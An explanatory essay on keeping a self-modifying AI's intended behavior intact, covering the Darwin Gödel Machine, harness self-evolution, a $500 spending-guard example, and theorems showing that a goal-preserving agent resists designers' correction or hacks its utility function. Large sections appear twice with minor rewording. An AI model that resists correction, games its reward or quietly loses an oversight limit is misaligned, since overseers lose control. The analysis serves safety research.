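# Preserving intended behavior when AI systems modify or redesign their own code

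## What it means for a system that changes itself to keep its behavior

Self-modification is a change an AI system makes to its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights that persists into later runs. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does. The harness is everything around a language model that makes it an agent: prompts, code, tools, memory, and the orchestration that decides which call comes next. The version that runs after a self-modification is called the successor. People who depend on the system need the successor to keep doing what they intended and, above all, to stay within the limits they set.

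In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the rewrite worthwhile, but a practical version remained out of reach. Language models that write code made another approach possible, in which a system proposes an edit and then tests it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several such systems. Gödel Agent patches its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools in the middle of a software task. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the related Huxley-Gödel Machine produce branching lineages of coding agents. Some systems can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes of Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that systems do retain useful changes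 and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

### One loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent made up of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced and begins each loop by drawing a parent from it. Agents are more likely to be drawn if they score well and have few working children so far. An agent that solves half its test tasks is about ten times as likely to be drawn as one that solves a fifth, if neither has working children, but every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of being drawn.

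Next, a separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, picks one general improvement, and writes it up as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code to produce a child. The child first attempts 10 programming tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the top scorers went on to a further 140.

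A child agent is kept if it compiles and can edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of the children in the main experiment met this lax standard, so nearly half of the self-modifications left an agent that could no longer perform its most basic function.

After 80 loops, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. Its ancestors had gained finer editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. The lax rule seems to have helped. The winning lineage includes two agents that scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues built every new version on the most recent working one instead of drawing from an archive, the best score was 23.0%, and when they always built on the top scorer, it was 39.7%. This is awkward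 for anyone who wants to preserve behavior, because tolerating temporary losses went together with faster progress here. An archive still keeps those losses away from users, provided that nobody deploys an agent merely because it is in the archive.

The system was not allowed to change the model's weights, the archive or the method of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran everything in sandboxes and kept a record of each change. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out a desired quality such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over generations.

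### Harnesses, weights and laboratories

The same practice has spread well beyond this one design. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines harness self-evolution as repeatedly revising a harness based on the agent's own runs while keeping the weights fixed. Later runs must load the accepted revisions, and the system must remain able to make more. A new rule for what to remember counts as self-evolution under this definition, but a growing log file does not.

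Some of these edits change text that the model reads, such as instructions, stored lessons or the order of steps in a workflow. Others change code that the computer executes, such as a tool, the agent's main loop or the way components connect. Such edits avoid the cost of retraining and work even on a model available only through a company's interface, and people can read them line by line. Their effects can be large. In one case that Wei and colleagues cite, revising the harness and written skills of a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, raised its score on a test of spreadsheet work from 30% to 78%. Under their definition, the agent must not be able to edit the final scoring of its work.

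Other systems change the weights. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes loops that update only the model, loops that update only memory, tools or interface, and mixed loops that do both. The distinction matters for preserving behavior because changes to weights are harder to review than changes to code. A reviewer can compare two versions of a Python file and see which lines differ. A computer can also list the differences between two sets of weights, but the list is millions or billions of numbers long and reveals almost nothing about what the network will now do.

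AI companies run a slower form of the loop, with people in it. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the new production code the company merges, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude* (Ghosh, 2026). Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving the result (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Models at these companies now help write the software around their successors, but the code figures cover all kinds of code and do not show how much of it trains or runs the next model.

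### A purchasing agent with a limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies, on one condition: the agent must ask a person before its spending for the day passes $500. That condition is an alignment property, meaning a statement about what the system must or must not do that should hold in every version. Inside the harness, a short function guards it:

```python
def needs_approval(amount, spent_today):
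    return amount + spent_today > 500
```

With $420 already spent, an $80 order brings the day's total to exactly $500 and goes through. A $95 order would bring it to $515, so the agent has to stop and ask.

Now let the agent revise its own harness. It might make a small edit, say so that the remaining budget has a name and other code can log it:

```python
def needs_approval(amount, spent_today):
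    remaining = 500 - spent_today
    return amount > remaining
```

Or it might throw the function away and write a new one from the English sentence, adding up the day's purchases from the ledger instead of relying on a running total:

```python
def needs_approval(order, ledger, today):
    spent = sum(p.amount for p in ledger if p.date == today)
    return spent + order.amount > 500
```

Whether either version keeps the old behavior depends on what "keeps" means, and there are at least four candidates.

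The strictest definition is equivalence, which requires two versions to give the same output for every input the component has to handle, such as every positive amount of money. Equivalence covers everything the code returns, including the text of error messages. It is a reasonable requirement for a three-line guard, but close to useless for a whole agent built on a language model, which may word the same request differently on two runs of the same version.

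A looser requirement is that the successor behave the same way on permitted inputs. It must place the same orders and ask a person the same questions in the same situations, though its wording, log lines and speed may differ. This is roughly what programmers hope for when they refactor code, which means restructuring it without intending to change what it does. But this requirement rules out improving what the agent buys, and improvement is usually the reason for the self-modification.

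Preserving a stated property leaves the successor free to change in any way that keeps the property true. Here the property is that the agent never spends more than $500 in a day without a person's prior consent. Very different agents satisfy it, including one that asks before every purchase and one that never buys anything. The property protects only the behavior it mentions, so someone has to think to include each behavior that should be preserved.

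Under the loosest definition, a system keeps its behavior if the new version's average test score falls no more than a set amount below the old version's. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin. For example, a test suite might have 1,000 purchasing tasks, eight of which exceed the spending limit and require approval, and a margin of one percentage point. A successor that never asks for approval fails those eight tasks but loses only 0.8 points, so it passes. If it has also become better at finding low prices, its score may even go up.

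An equivalent successor behaves the same, and a successor that behaves the same keeps every property of that behavior and any score that depends on it. But keeping a property doesn't guarantee keeping a score, or the reverse, since an agent can keep the limit and become very bad at shopping, or become excellent at shopping and lose the limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine preserves very little by any of these standards. It has no margin, since low scorers stay in the archive, and the only property it firmly requires is that the successor can still edit code. This isn't a flaw in a search for better coding agents, but it means that a guard like the one above would survive such a loop only by luck, or because some test happened to exercise it.

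### Why the parts can be unchanged and the property lost

The spending limit must hold for the whole system, and the guard is only one of the parts it depends on. Suppose the agent leaves every function unchanged but changes the schedule so that two copies shop at the same time. Each copy has a $300 order, reads the day's total as zero, and calls the guard, which correctly determines that $300 is below the limit. Both orders go out, and the company has spent $600 without anyone being asked. A proof that the new guard is equivalent to the old one would be valid but would not reveal the problem, since the guard's code has not changed.

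Other changes can have the same effect. The agent might acquire a tool for renewing subscriptions that never calls the guard, or write into its memory that store credit does not count as spending. Wei and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which changes to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can alter the inputs and assumptions of unchanged components. Changes to text can do this as readily as changes to code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a standing instruction to skip a security check passed from version to version.

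Preserving behavior therefore requires checking both that a changed part still does what it did and that the property still follows from the parts taken together. Most tools for checking code address the first check.

### When an agent would keep its goals on purpose

The purchasing agent's failures were all accidental, but an agent might also change its goals deliberately. Theorists worried about this well before language-model agents existed. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable agent would generally refuse to change its goals, because they are more likely to be achieved if its future self still pursues them.

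Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems and found when it fails. In their model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the rules it will follow next. It can adopt any new policy, which picks actions, or any new utility function, which scores outcomes. Which changes it makes depends on how it evaluates the future.

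| Agent | Goals used to judge the future | Future actions it predicts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Either kind | It changes its goals to something trivial |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Those of its present self | It is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Those of its actual successor | It keeps its goals, and resists correction |

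One example is a chess program that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug that lets it
replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, by typing a certain command instead of making a move. For a hedonistic agent, this is the best move, because the new utility function will give every future the highest score. An ignorant agent has no reason to prefer or avoid the command, because it predicts its future moves as if no modification had happened. A realistic agent predicts that its modified successor would stop trying to win. It evaluates that outcome with its current utility function, which values winning, so it doesn't type the command.

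The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose all its choices so far have been optimal by its original goals, and it now considers a successor that would act worse, by those goals, after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, adopting that successor has strictly lower expected utility than staying as it is. An optimal agent therefore rejects the successor, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a weaker result, for an agent that modifies itself only when the change brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes.

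The theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that its own actions never lead to. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. It protects the goal as written, even if that goal is bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist designers who want to repair a faulty goal, and that an agent meant to keep learning its goal might modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out the chess program hacking the chessboard to make it report a win.

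Then there is the assumption of perfect choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced it with an agent whose choice may fall short of the best by a small amount ε in expected utility. The agent discounts the future: utility one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is a number below 1. A loss of size δ that arrives at step t therefore weighs just γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent chooses its first successor. So long as that product stays below ε, the agent may accept the successor and still be within its tolerance. The loss at step t can then be as large as

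ε / γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1 / (1 − γ),

where the ceiling is all the utility there is to lose. This grows exponentially. With γ at 0.99 and an initial error of one ten-thousandth of the ceiling, the bound reaches total loss after a little over 900 steps. With γ at 0.9 it takes fewer than 90. An equally imperfect agent that cannot modify itself never falls more than ε behind, because it has to choose afresh at each step and cannot commit itself to a bad successor.

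Mistakes about the world or the goal are less dangerous in this respect. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε per step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), and this bound does not grow over time.

These worst cases apply to agents with unlimited power over themselves and no person to correct them, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay this fast. I would not use either theorem to predict what happens to a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, because it has no written utility function and accepts successors based on a few dozen test tasks.

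## What it means for a system that changes itself to keep its behavior

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights, and that persists into later runs. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does. In an agent built on a language model, the other parts are called the harness, which also includes the orchestration that decides which call comes next. The version that runs after a self-modification is called the successor. People who depend on the system need the successor to keep doing what they intended and, above all, to stay within the limits they set.

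In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the rewrite worthwhile, but a practical version stayed out of reach. Language models that write code made it possible to propose an edit and test it instead. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several systems of this kind. Gödel Agent patches its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools in the middle of a software task. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the related Huxley-Gödel Machine produce family trees of coding agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that systems do retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better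 at producing the next ones, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that is unrestricted or that reliably accelerates.

### One loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent consisting of a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system keeps an archive of every working agent it has produced. It begins each loop by randomly drawing a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few working children so far. An agent that solves half its test tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth and has the same number of working children, but every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of being chosen.

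Next, a separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, picks one general improvement, and writes it up as a feature request. The parent then implements the request in its own code, producing a child. The child attempts 10 programming tasks, which mainly test whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more, and in the main experiment the top scorers went on to a further 140.

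A child, the agent produced by a self-modification, is kept if it compiles and can edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of the children in the main experiment could still edit code, the most basic part of their job.

After 80 loops, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports in open-source projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. Its ancestors had acquired more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts and choosing among them. Keeping agents that scored worse than their parents seems to have helped, since the best agent's lineage includes two of them. When Zhang and colleagues built each new version on the most recent working one instead of drawing from an archive, the best score was 23.0%, and when they always built on the top scorer, it was 39.7%. This is awkward for anyone who wants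 to preserve behavior, because tolerating temporary losses went together with faster progress here. An archive does at least keep those losses away from users, provided that nobody deploys an agent merely because it is in the archive.

The system was not allowed to modify the model's weights, the archive or the method of choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues also ran everything in sandboxes and kept a record of each change. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out a desired quality such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next.

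### Harnesses, weights and laboratories

The practice has spread well beyond this one design. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines harness self-evolution as the repeated revision of a harness based on the agent's own runs, while the model's weights stay fixed. Later runs must load the accepted revisions, and the system must remain able to make more. A new rule for what to remember counts as a revision, but a growing log file does not.

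Some of these edits change text that the model reads, such as instructions, stored lessons or the order of steps in a workflow. Others change code that the computer executes, such as a tool, the agent's main loop or the way components connect. Such edits avoid the expense of retraining, work even on a model available only through a company's interface, and can be read line by line. They can still have large effects. In one case that Wei and colleagues cite, revising the harness and written skills of a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, raised its score on a test of spreadsheet work from 30% to 78%. Their definition requires that the agent be unable to edit the final scoring of its work.

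Other systems change their weights. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) separates loops that update only the model, loops that update only memory, tools or interface, and mixed loops that do both. The distinction matters for preserving behavior because changes to weights are harder to review than changes to code. A reviewer can compare two versions of a Python file and see which lines differ. A computer can also list the differences between two sets of weights, but the list is millions or billions of numbers long, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from it about what the network will now do.

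AI companies run a slower form of the loop, with people in it. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the new production code the company merges. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approve it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The code figures cover all kinds of code, so they do not show how much of it trains or runs the next model, but models at these companies now help write the software around their successors.

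### A purchasing agent with a limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy its supplies, on one condition: the agent must ask a person before its spending for the day passes $500. That condition is an alignment property, meaning a statement about what the system must or must not do that should hold in every version. Inside the harness, a short function guards it:

```python
def needs_approval(amount, spent_today):
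    return amount + spent_today > 500
```

With $420 already spent, an order for $80 brings the day's total to exactly $500 and goes through. An order for $95 would bring it to $515, so the agent has to stop and ask.

Now let the agent revise its own harness. It might make a small edit, say so that the remaining budget has a name and is easy to log:

```python
def needs_approval(amount, spent_today):
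    remaining = 500 - spent_today
    return amount > remaining
```

Or it might throw the function away and write a new one from the English sentence, adding up the day's purchases from the ledger instead of relying on a running total:

```python
def needs_approval(order, ledger, today):
    spent = sum(p.amount for p in ledger if p.date == today)
    return spent + order.amount > 500
```

Whether either version keeps the old behavior depends on what "keeps" means, and there are at least four candidates.

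The strictest standard is equivalence, which means that two versions give the same output for every permitted input. Permitted inputs are the ones the component has to handle, such as positive amounts of money. Equivalence covers everything the code returns, including the text of error messages. It is a reasonable requirement for a two-line guard, but it is close to useless for a whole agent built on a language model, because the same version may word the same request differently on two runs.

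A looser standard requires the same behavior only on permitted inputs. The successor places the same orders and asks a person the same questions in the same situations, but its wording, log lines and speed may differ. This is roughly what programmers hope for when they refactor, or restructure code without intending to change what it does. However, this standard rules out improving what the agent buys, and improvement is usually the reason for the self-modification.

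When a system has to preserve only a stated property, its successor can behave differently in any way that keeps the property true. Suppose the property is that no day's spending exceeds $500 without a person's prior consent. An agent that asks permission for every purchase, however small, satisfies it, as does one that never buys anything. The property protects only the behavior it mentions, so someone has to think of everything that needs protecting and include it.

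Under the loosest proposed definition, a system keeps its behavior if the new version's average score on a set of tests is no more than a fixed amount below the old version's. This amount is called the non-inferiority margin. For example, a test suite might have 1,000 purchasing tasks, eight of which exceed the spending limit and need approval, and a margin of one percentage point. A new version that never asks anyone for approval fails those eight tasks, loses 0.8 points, and passes. Its score may rise if it has also become better at other tasks, such as finding cheap toner.

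These senses are only partly ordered by strength. An equivalent successor behaves the same, and a successor that behaves the same keeps every property of that behavior and any score that depends on it. But preserving a property does not guarantee preserving a score, or vice versa. An agent could become an excellent shopper and still lose the limit, for example. The Darwin Gödel Machine preserves very little by any of these standards. It has no margin, since low scorers stay in the archive, and its one firm condition is a stated property, that the successor can still edit code. This is not a flaw in a search for better coding agents, but a guard like the one above would survive such a loop only by luck, or because some test happened to exercise it.

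### Why the parts can be unchanged and the property lost

The spending limit is a property of the whole system, and it depends on more than the guard. Suppose the agent leaves every function unchanged but alters the schedule so that two copies of it shop at the same time. Each copy has a $300 order. Each reads the day's total, finds zero, and calls the guard, which correctly returns that $300 is below the limit. Both orders go out, and the agent has spent $600 without asking anyone. A proof that the new guard is equivalent to the old one would be valid, since the guard's code hasn't changed, but it would not prevent the overspending.

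The same result can come about in other ways. The agent might acquire a tool for renewing subscriptions that never calls the guard, or write into its memory that store credit is not spending. Wei and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which changes to shared context, scheduling or error recovery can alter the inputs and assumptions of unchanged components. Changes to text can do this as readily as changes to code. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a standing instruction to skip a security check passed from version to version.

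Someone therefore has to check both that a changed part still does what it did before and that the property still follows from all the parts together.

### When an agent would keep its goals on purpose

The purchasing agent's failures were all accidental, but an agent might also change its goals deliberately. Theorists worried about this well before language-model agents existed. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent would generally refuse to change its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it.

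*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into theorems and identifies where it fails. In the paper's model, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and the rules it will follow next. It can adopt any new policy, which picks actions, or any new utility function, which scores outcomes. Which rules it chooses depends on how it evaluates the future.

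| Agent | Goals used to judge the future | Future actions it predicts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have by then | Either kind | It changes its goals to something trivial |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Those of its present self | It is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present goals | Those of its actual successor | It keeps its goals, and resists correction |

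In their example, a chess program that is rewarded for winning finds a bug that lets it type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. For a hedonistic agent, this is the best move because every future will then get the top score. An ignorant agent has no reason to prefer or avoid the command, since it predicts its future moves as if no modification had happened. A realistic agent predicts that its successor would stop playing to win, judges that outcome by its current utility function, and so does not enter the command.

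The proof for the realistic agent is by induction. Suppose all its choices so far have been optimal by its original goals, and it now considers a successor that would act worse, by those goals, after some possible observation. The agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting that successor has strictly lower expected utility than staying as it is. An agent that always chooses optimally therefore rejects it, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. Bill Hibbard proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition and showed that every optimal policy makes only harmless changes.

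The theorem covers only histories that the agent reaches, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that its own actions never bring about. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. The agent keeps its goal as written, even if that goal is bad. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist designers who want to fix a faulty goal, and that an agent meant to keep learning its goal might modify itself to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program hacking the chessboard so that it reports a win.

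Then there is the assumption of perfect choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced it with an agent whose choice may fall short of the best by a small amount ε in expected utility. The agent discounts the future: utility one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is a number below 1. A loss of size δ that arrives at step t therefore weighs just γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent chooses its first successor. So long as that product does not exceed ε, the agent may accept the successor and still be within its tolerance. The loss at step t can then be as large as

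ε / γ^(t−1), up to a ceiling of 1 / (1 − γ),

where the ceiling is all the utility there is to lose. This grows exponentially. With γ at 0.99 and an initial error of one ten-thousandth of the ceiling, the bound reaches total loss after a little over 900 steps. With γ at 0.9 it takes fewer than 90. An agent with the same tolerance that cannot modify itself never falls more than ε behind.

Mistakes about the world or about the goal are less dangerous in this respect, because self-modification does not make them worse. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by at most ε per step, it loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ), and this bound is the same at step one and step one million.

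These are worst cases for agents that have unlimited power to change themselves and no person to correct them. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay this fast. Neither theorem predicts how a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine will behave, because it has no written utility function and accepts successors based on a few test tasks. But such a system clearly chooses imperfectly, so the reassuring theorem hardly applies to it. Accidents like the double order can also happen without any change of goals.

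### Small steps or rewrites

People disagree about whether a system that edits itself better preserves its intended behavior, above all safe behavior, through many small checked changes or through occasional rewrites. Those who favor small changes argue that someone can find the damage before it spreads if each change is small enough to read, test and undo. Those who favor rewrites argue that long chains of edits obscure the original intention, so it is safer to rebuild a component now and then from a specification, a statement of what the system should do that is separate from its code. A more demanding position is that a system should adopt a change only with a proof that it preserves what matters, because tests only sample the possible inputs. Others worry less about the size of a change than about which parts of the system it can affect. They would put the limits on changes, and the tests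 and rules for accepting them, in a part that the system may not change.

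## The case for many small checked changes

Programmers worked out the case for small changes long before programs began to edit themselves. In *Refactoring* (1999), Martin Fowler taught programmers to restructure code in tiny edits and run the tests after each one. Kent Beck's test-driven development also proceeds in small steps. As Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a developer writes a test that fails because some behavior is missing, writes enough code to make it pass, and then improves the design while keeping every test passing. The stored tests then serve as regression tests, which programmers run after each change to check that what worked still works. *Continuous Delivery* (2010), by Jez Humble and David Farley, extended this practice to releases by putting every change through the same automated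 checks, so that the software is always ready to ship.

Small steps can still add up to a large redesign. Suppose the purchasing agent wants its spending guard to use the ledger instead of a running total. It could begin by computing both totals and acting only on the old one:

```python
def needs_approval(amount, spent_today, ledger, today):
    from_ledger = sum(p.amount for p in ledger if p.date == today)
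    if from_ledger != spent_today:
        log_mismatch(spent_today, from_ledger)
    return amount + spent_today > 500
```

The guard's result still depends only on the running total, so the agent asks for approval in the same cases as before. After a week, the log might show that the ledger dates a purchase by when the supplier confirms it, so an order placed just before midnight counts toward the next day. People can decide which date is right before any purchase depends on it. The agent then switches the guard to the ledger and, in a third change, deletes the running total. If it had replaced the guard all at once, people might have discovered the discrepancy only after an unapproved purchase.

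### The induction

The argument for small changes is a proof by induction. Let P(k) mean that version k of the system has some property, such as the purchasing agent's spending limit.

1. P(0) is true: the first version has the property.
2. Whenever P(k) is true and the system adopts a change, P(k + 1) is true.

Every version therefore has the property, no matter how many changes have been made. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the adoption step for self-evolving agents in the same form. If a proposed change passes validation, the changed agent becomes the next version. Otherwise the current version keeps running, so a rejected change does no harm. But the theory counts an adoption as reliable if the agent's average reward on users' tasks rises, which does not guarantee that the agent keeps its spending limit.

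The induction needs an exact property, one that each version either has or lacks. Equivalence works because it carries over from step to step. If version 2 is equivalent to version 1, and version 1 to version 0, then version 2 is equivalent to version 0. "Almost as safe as the last version" does not carry over, because many small losses of safety can add up to a large one. The induction also needs a check that never errs. If the check occasionally accepts a change that destroys the property, the conclusion is only probable, and it becomes less probable with every change.

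The induction works for changes of any size, but small changes are easier to check because most checks start from the difference between two versions. If a check could establish the property for any version from scratch, the system could replace all its code every night and wouldn't need the induction. A reviewer who assumes the old guard was right can see that `amount > 500 - spent_today` is the old condition with `spent_today` subtracted from both sides, and approve the change in seconds. This is far less work than re-examining the whole agent, but it depends on the old version having been right and on the reviewer knowing everything that the changed lines can affect. It can also miss unsafe behavior that appears only when several harmless changes combine.

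### Finding the change that broke something

Small changes also help when a check misses a problem. Suppose an agent has adopted 1,000 changes, and someone notices that it no longer asks for approval. Version 0 asked, so at least one of the changes broke the behavior. An engineer tests version 500. If it asks, the break came later, and if it doesn't, the break came earlier. Either way, 500 candidates remain. Each further test roughly halves that number, so ten tests are enough to find a change that broke the behavior. A million changes would take 20. Programmers call this method bisection, and the version-control program Git has a command for it.

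Bisection works only if someone has noticed the fault and has a test that shows it. Each intermediate version must still run. The fault must also persist once it appears, because if a behavior broke at change 200, recovered at 400 and broke again at 700, the search can end at either break.

Agents built on language models complicate the search because their behavior can vary from run to run. Suppose the faulty versions skip the approval in only one run out of five. A single good run is then weak evidence, since a faulty version produces one 80% of the time. It takes 21 runs of a version to bring the chance of missing the fault below 1%, because 0.8^21 is about 0.009. The whole search then takes up to 210 runs and has at most about a 10% chance of identifying the wrong version. Testing all 1,000 versions equally thoroughly would take up to 21,000 runs.

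Bisection narrows a fault down to a single change, so it is more useful when changes are small. An engineer can read a ten-line change and probably see the mistake, but if the change replaced 5,000 lines, the engineer knows only that the fault is somewhere in the replacement.

The faulty change is also easier to undo, provided that later changes don't rely on it. But restoring the old code doesn't reverse everything the faulty version did. Reverting a function won't get the company's money back, and a false note that the faulty version wrote into the agent's memory will remain unless someone removes it.

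### Evidence on the size of changes

For decades, studies of human programmers have linked large changes to failures. In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000), Audris Mockus and David Weiss modeled the probability that an update to a telephone-switching system would cause a failure. The developer's experience and the spread of the change across files and subsystems were both essential to the prediction.

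This kind of evidence has two weaknesses. Difficult work tends to need large changes, so the difficulty, rather than the size, may cause the failures. The studies also usually count failures per change, while a team cares about failures per finished piece of work. If a 500-line change fails 10% of the time and a 50-line change fails 2% of the time, the small change looks five times as safe, but the same work takes ten of them, and the chance that at least one fails is about 18%. With these numbers, small changes would be worthwhile only if their failures were milder or easier to repair.

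DORA, a Google research program that surveys software professionals every year, has long recommended working in small batches. Its 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in delivery stability, meaning more releases failed or needed rework. DORA suspected AI had made it too easy to produce large changes. In the 2025 report, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable. These findings are weak evidence that smaller changes would have prevented the drop, because they rely on people's descriptions of their own teams and batch size is only a proposed explanation.

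Experiments on self-modifying agents come closer to the question. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, divided a harness into five modules, such as tool use and the detection of finished tasks. An agent revised each module separately, starting from the same harness, and then merged the results and repaired conflicts between them. For comparison, it also revised all five modules together, and it revised an undivided harness without restrictions. Every strategy got the same total number of passes through the training tasks. Wu and colleagues then tested each resulting harness three times on 89 unfamiliar terminal tasks. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

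| Harness | Runs solved, of 267 | Tasks solved at least once, of 89 | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 127 | 52 | 27 |
| One module at a time, then merged | 140 | 58 | 32 |
| All modules together | 118 | 55 | 22 |
| Undivided, no restrictions | 124 | 57 | 22 |

The difference between 124 and 127 runs could easily be chance. The last two columns matter more for preserving behavior, because they show that both kinds of broad revision produced an agent that solved more tasks at least once but fewer reliably.

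Checking mattered about as much as restricting the edits. In the modular version, each update had to pass an automatic check of the code, a review of the changed lines for tricks that would help only on the training tasks, and a trial run on two tasks. When Wu and colleagues removed these checks, the number of solved runs fell from 140 to 129, barely above the starting version's total. The experiment varied the scope of the edits more than their length, since an agent confined to one module can still rewrite a lot of it.

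A smaller experiment gave a less clear answer. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, started with a 142-line harness in four modules. One method changed one module at a time and kept only changes that passed validation, while the other rewrote all four at once with no validation. On 40 unfamiliar bug-fixing tasks, the gradually changed harness solved 16 and the rewritten one 17. With a stronger model, the same harnesses solved 15 and 12. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that gradual changes work better, but the rewrite was ahead on the original model, and gaps this small are weak evidence either way.

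The comparison was also uneven. The rewrite had raised the agent's limit from 12 turns per task to 28, and its search used 24 trial runs, while the gradual method used 100. The clearest difference was that the rewritten harness used almost ten times as many tokens per task on the original model. The gradual method had also tried raising the turn limit, to 18, but rejected the change because the agent did worse on the validation tasks and exceeded its token budget, even though it did better on the tasks used to develop the change.

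Shah and Kathrotia give an example of how simultaneous edits go wrong. A new filter that shortens the agent's output may cut the error message that a new verification step needs. Each edit makes sense alone, and an agent that made them one at a time would have a chance to notice the conflict when it tested the second.

### Systems that work this way

Several builders of self-evolving agents now limit the agents' edits. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating a harness edit like a code change to a safety-critical system, with regression tests on tasks kept out of development, a trial release to a few users, and a way to roll back. The method in *RRSI* (2026) limits how many mechanisms may change in response to one round of feedback. According to *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), the RRSI method also gradually lowers the number of edits allowed in each proposal.

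*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a loop in which a model examines its own failures and proposes several narrow edits to its harness. The loop tests each edit on held-in tasks, for which the model sees records of its runs, and on held-out tasks, which it never sees. An edit is acceptable only if it raises the number of passes on at least one set and lowers it on neither. An edit that gains five passes on the held-in tasks and loses one on the held-out tasks therefore fails, even though the total rises by four.

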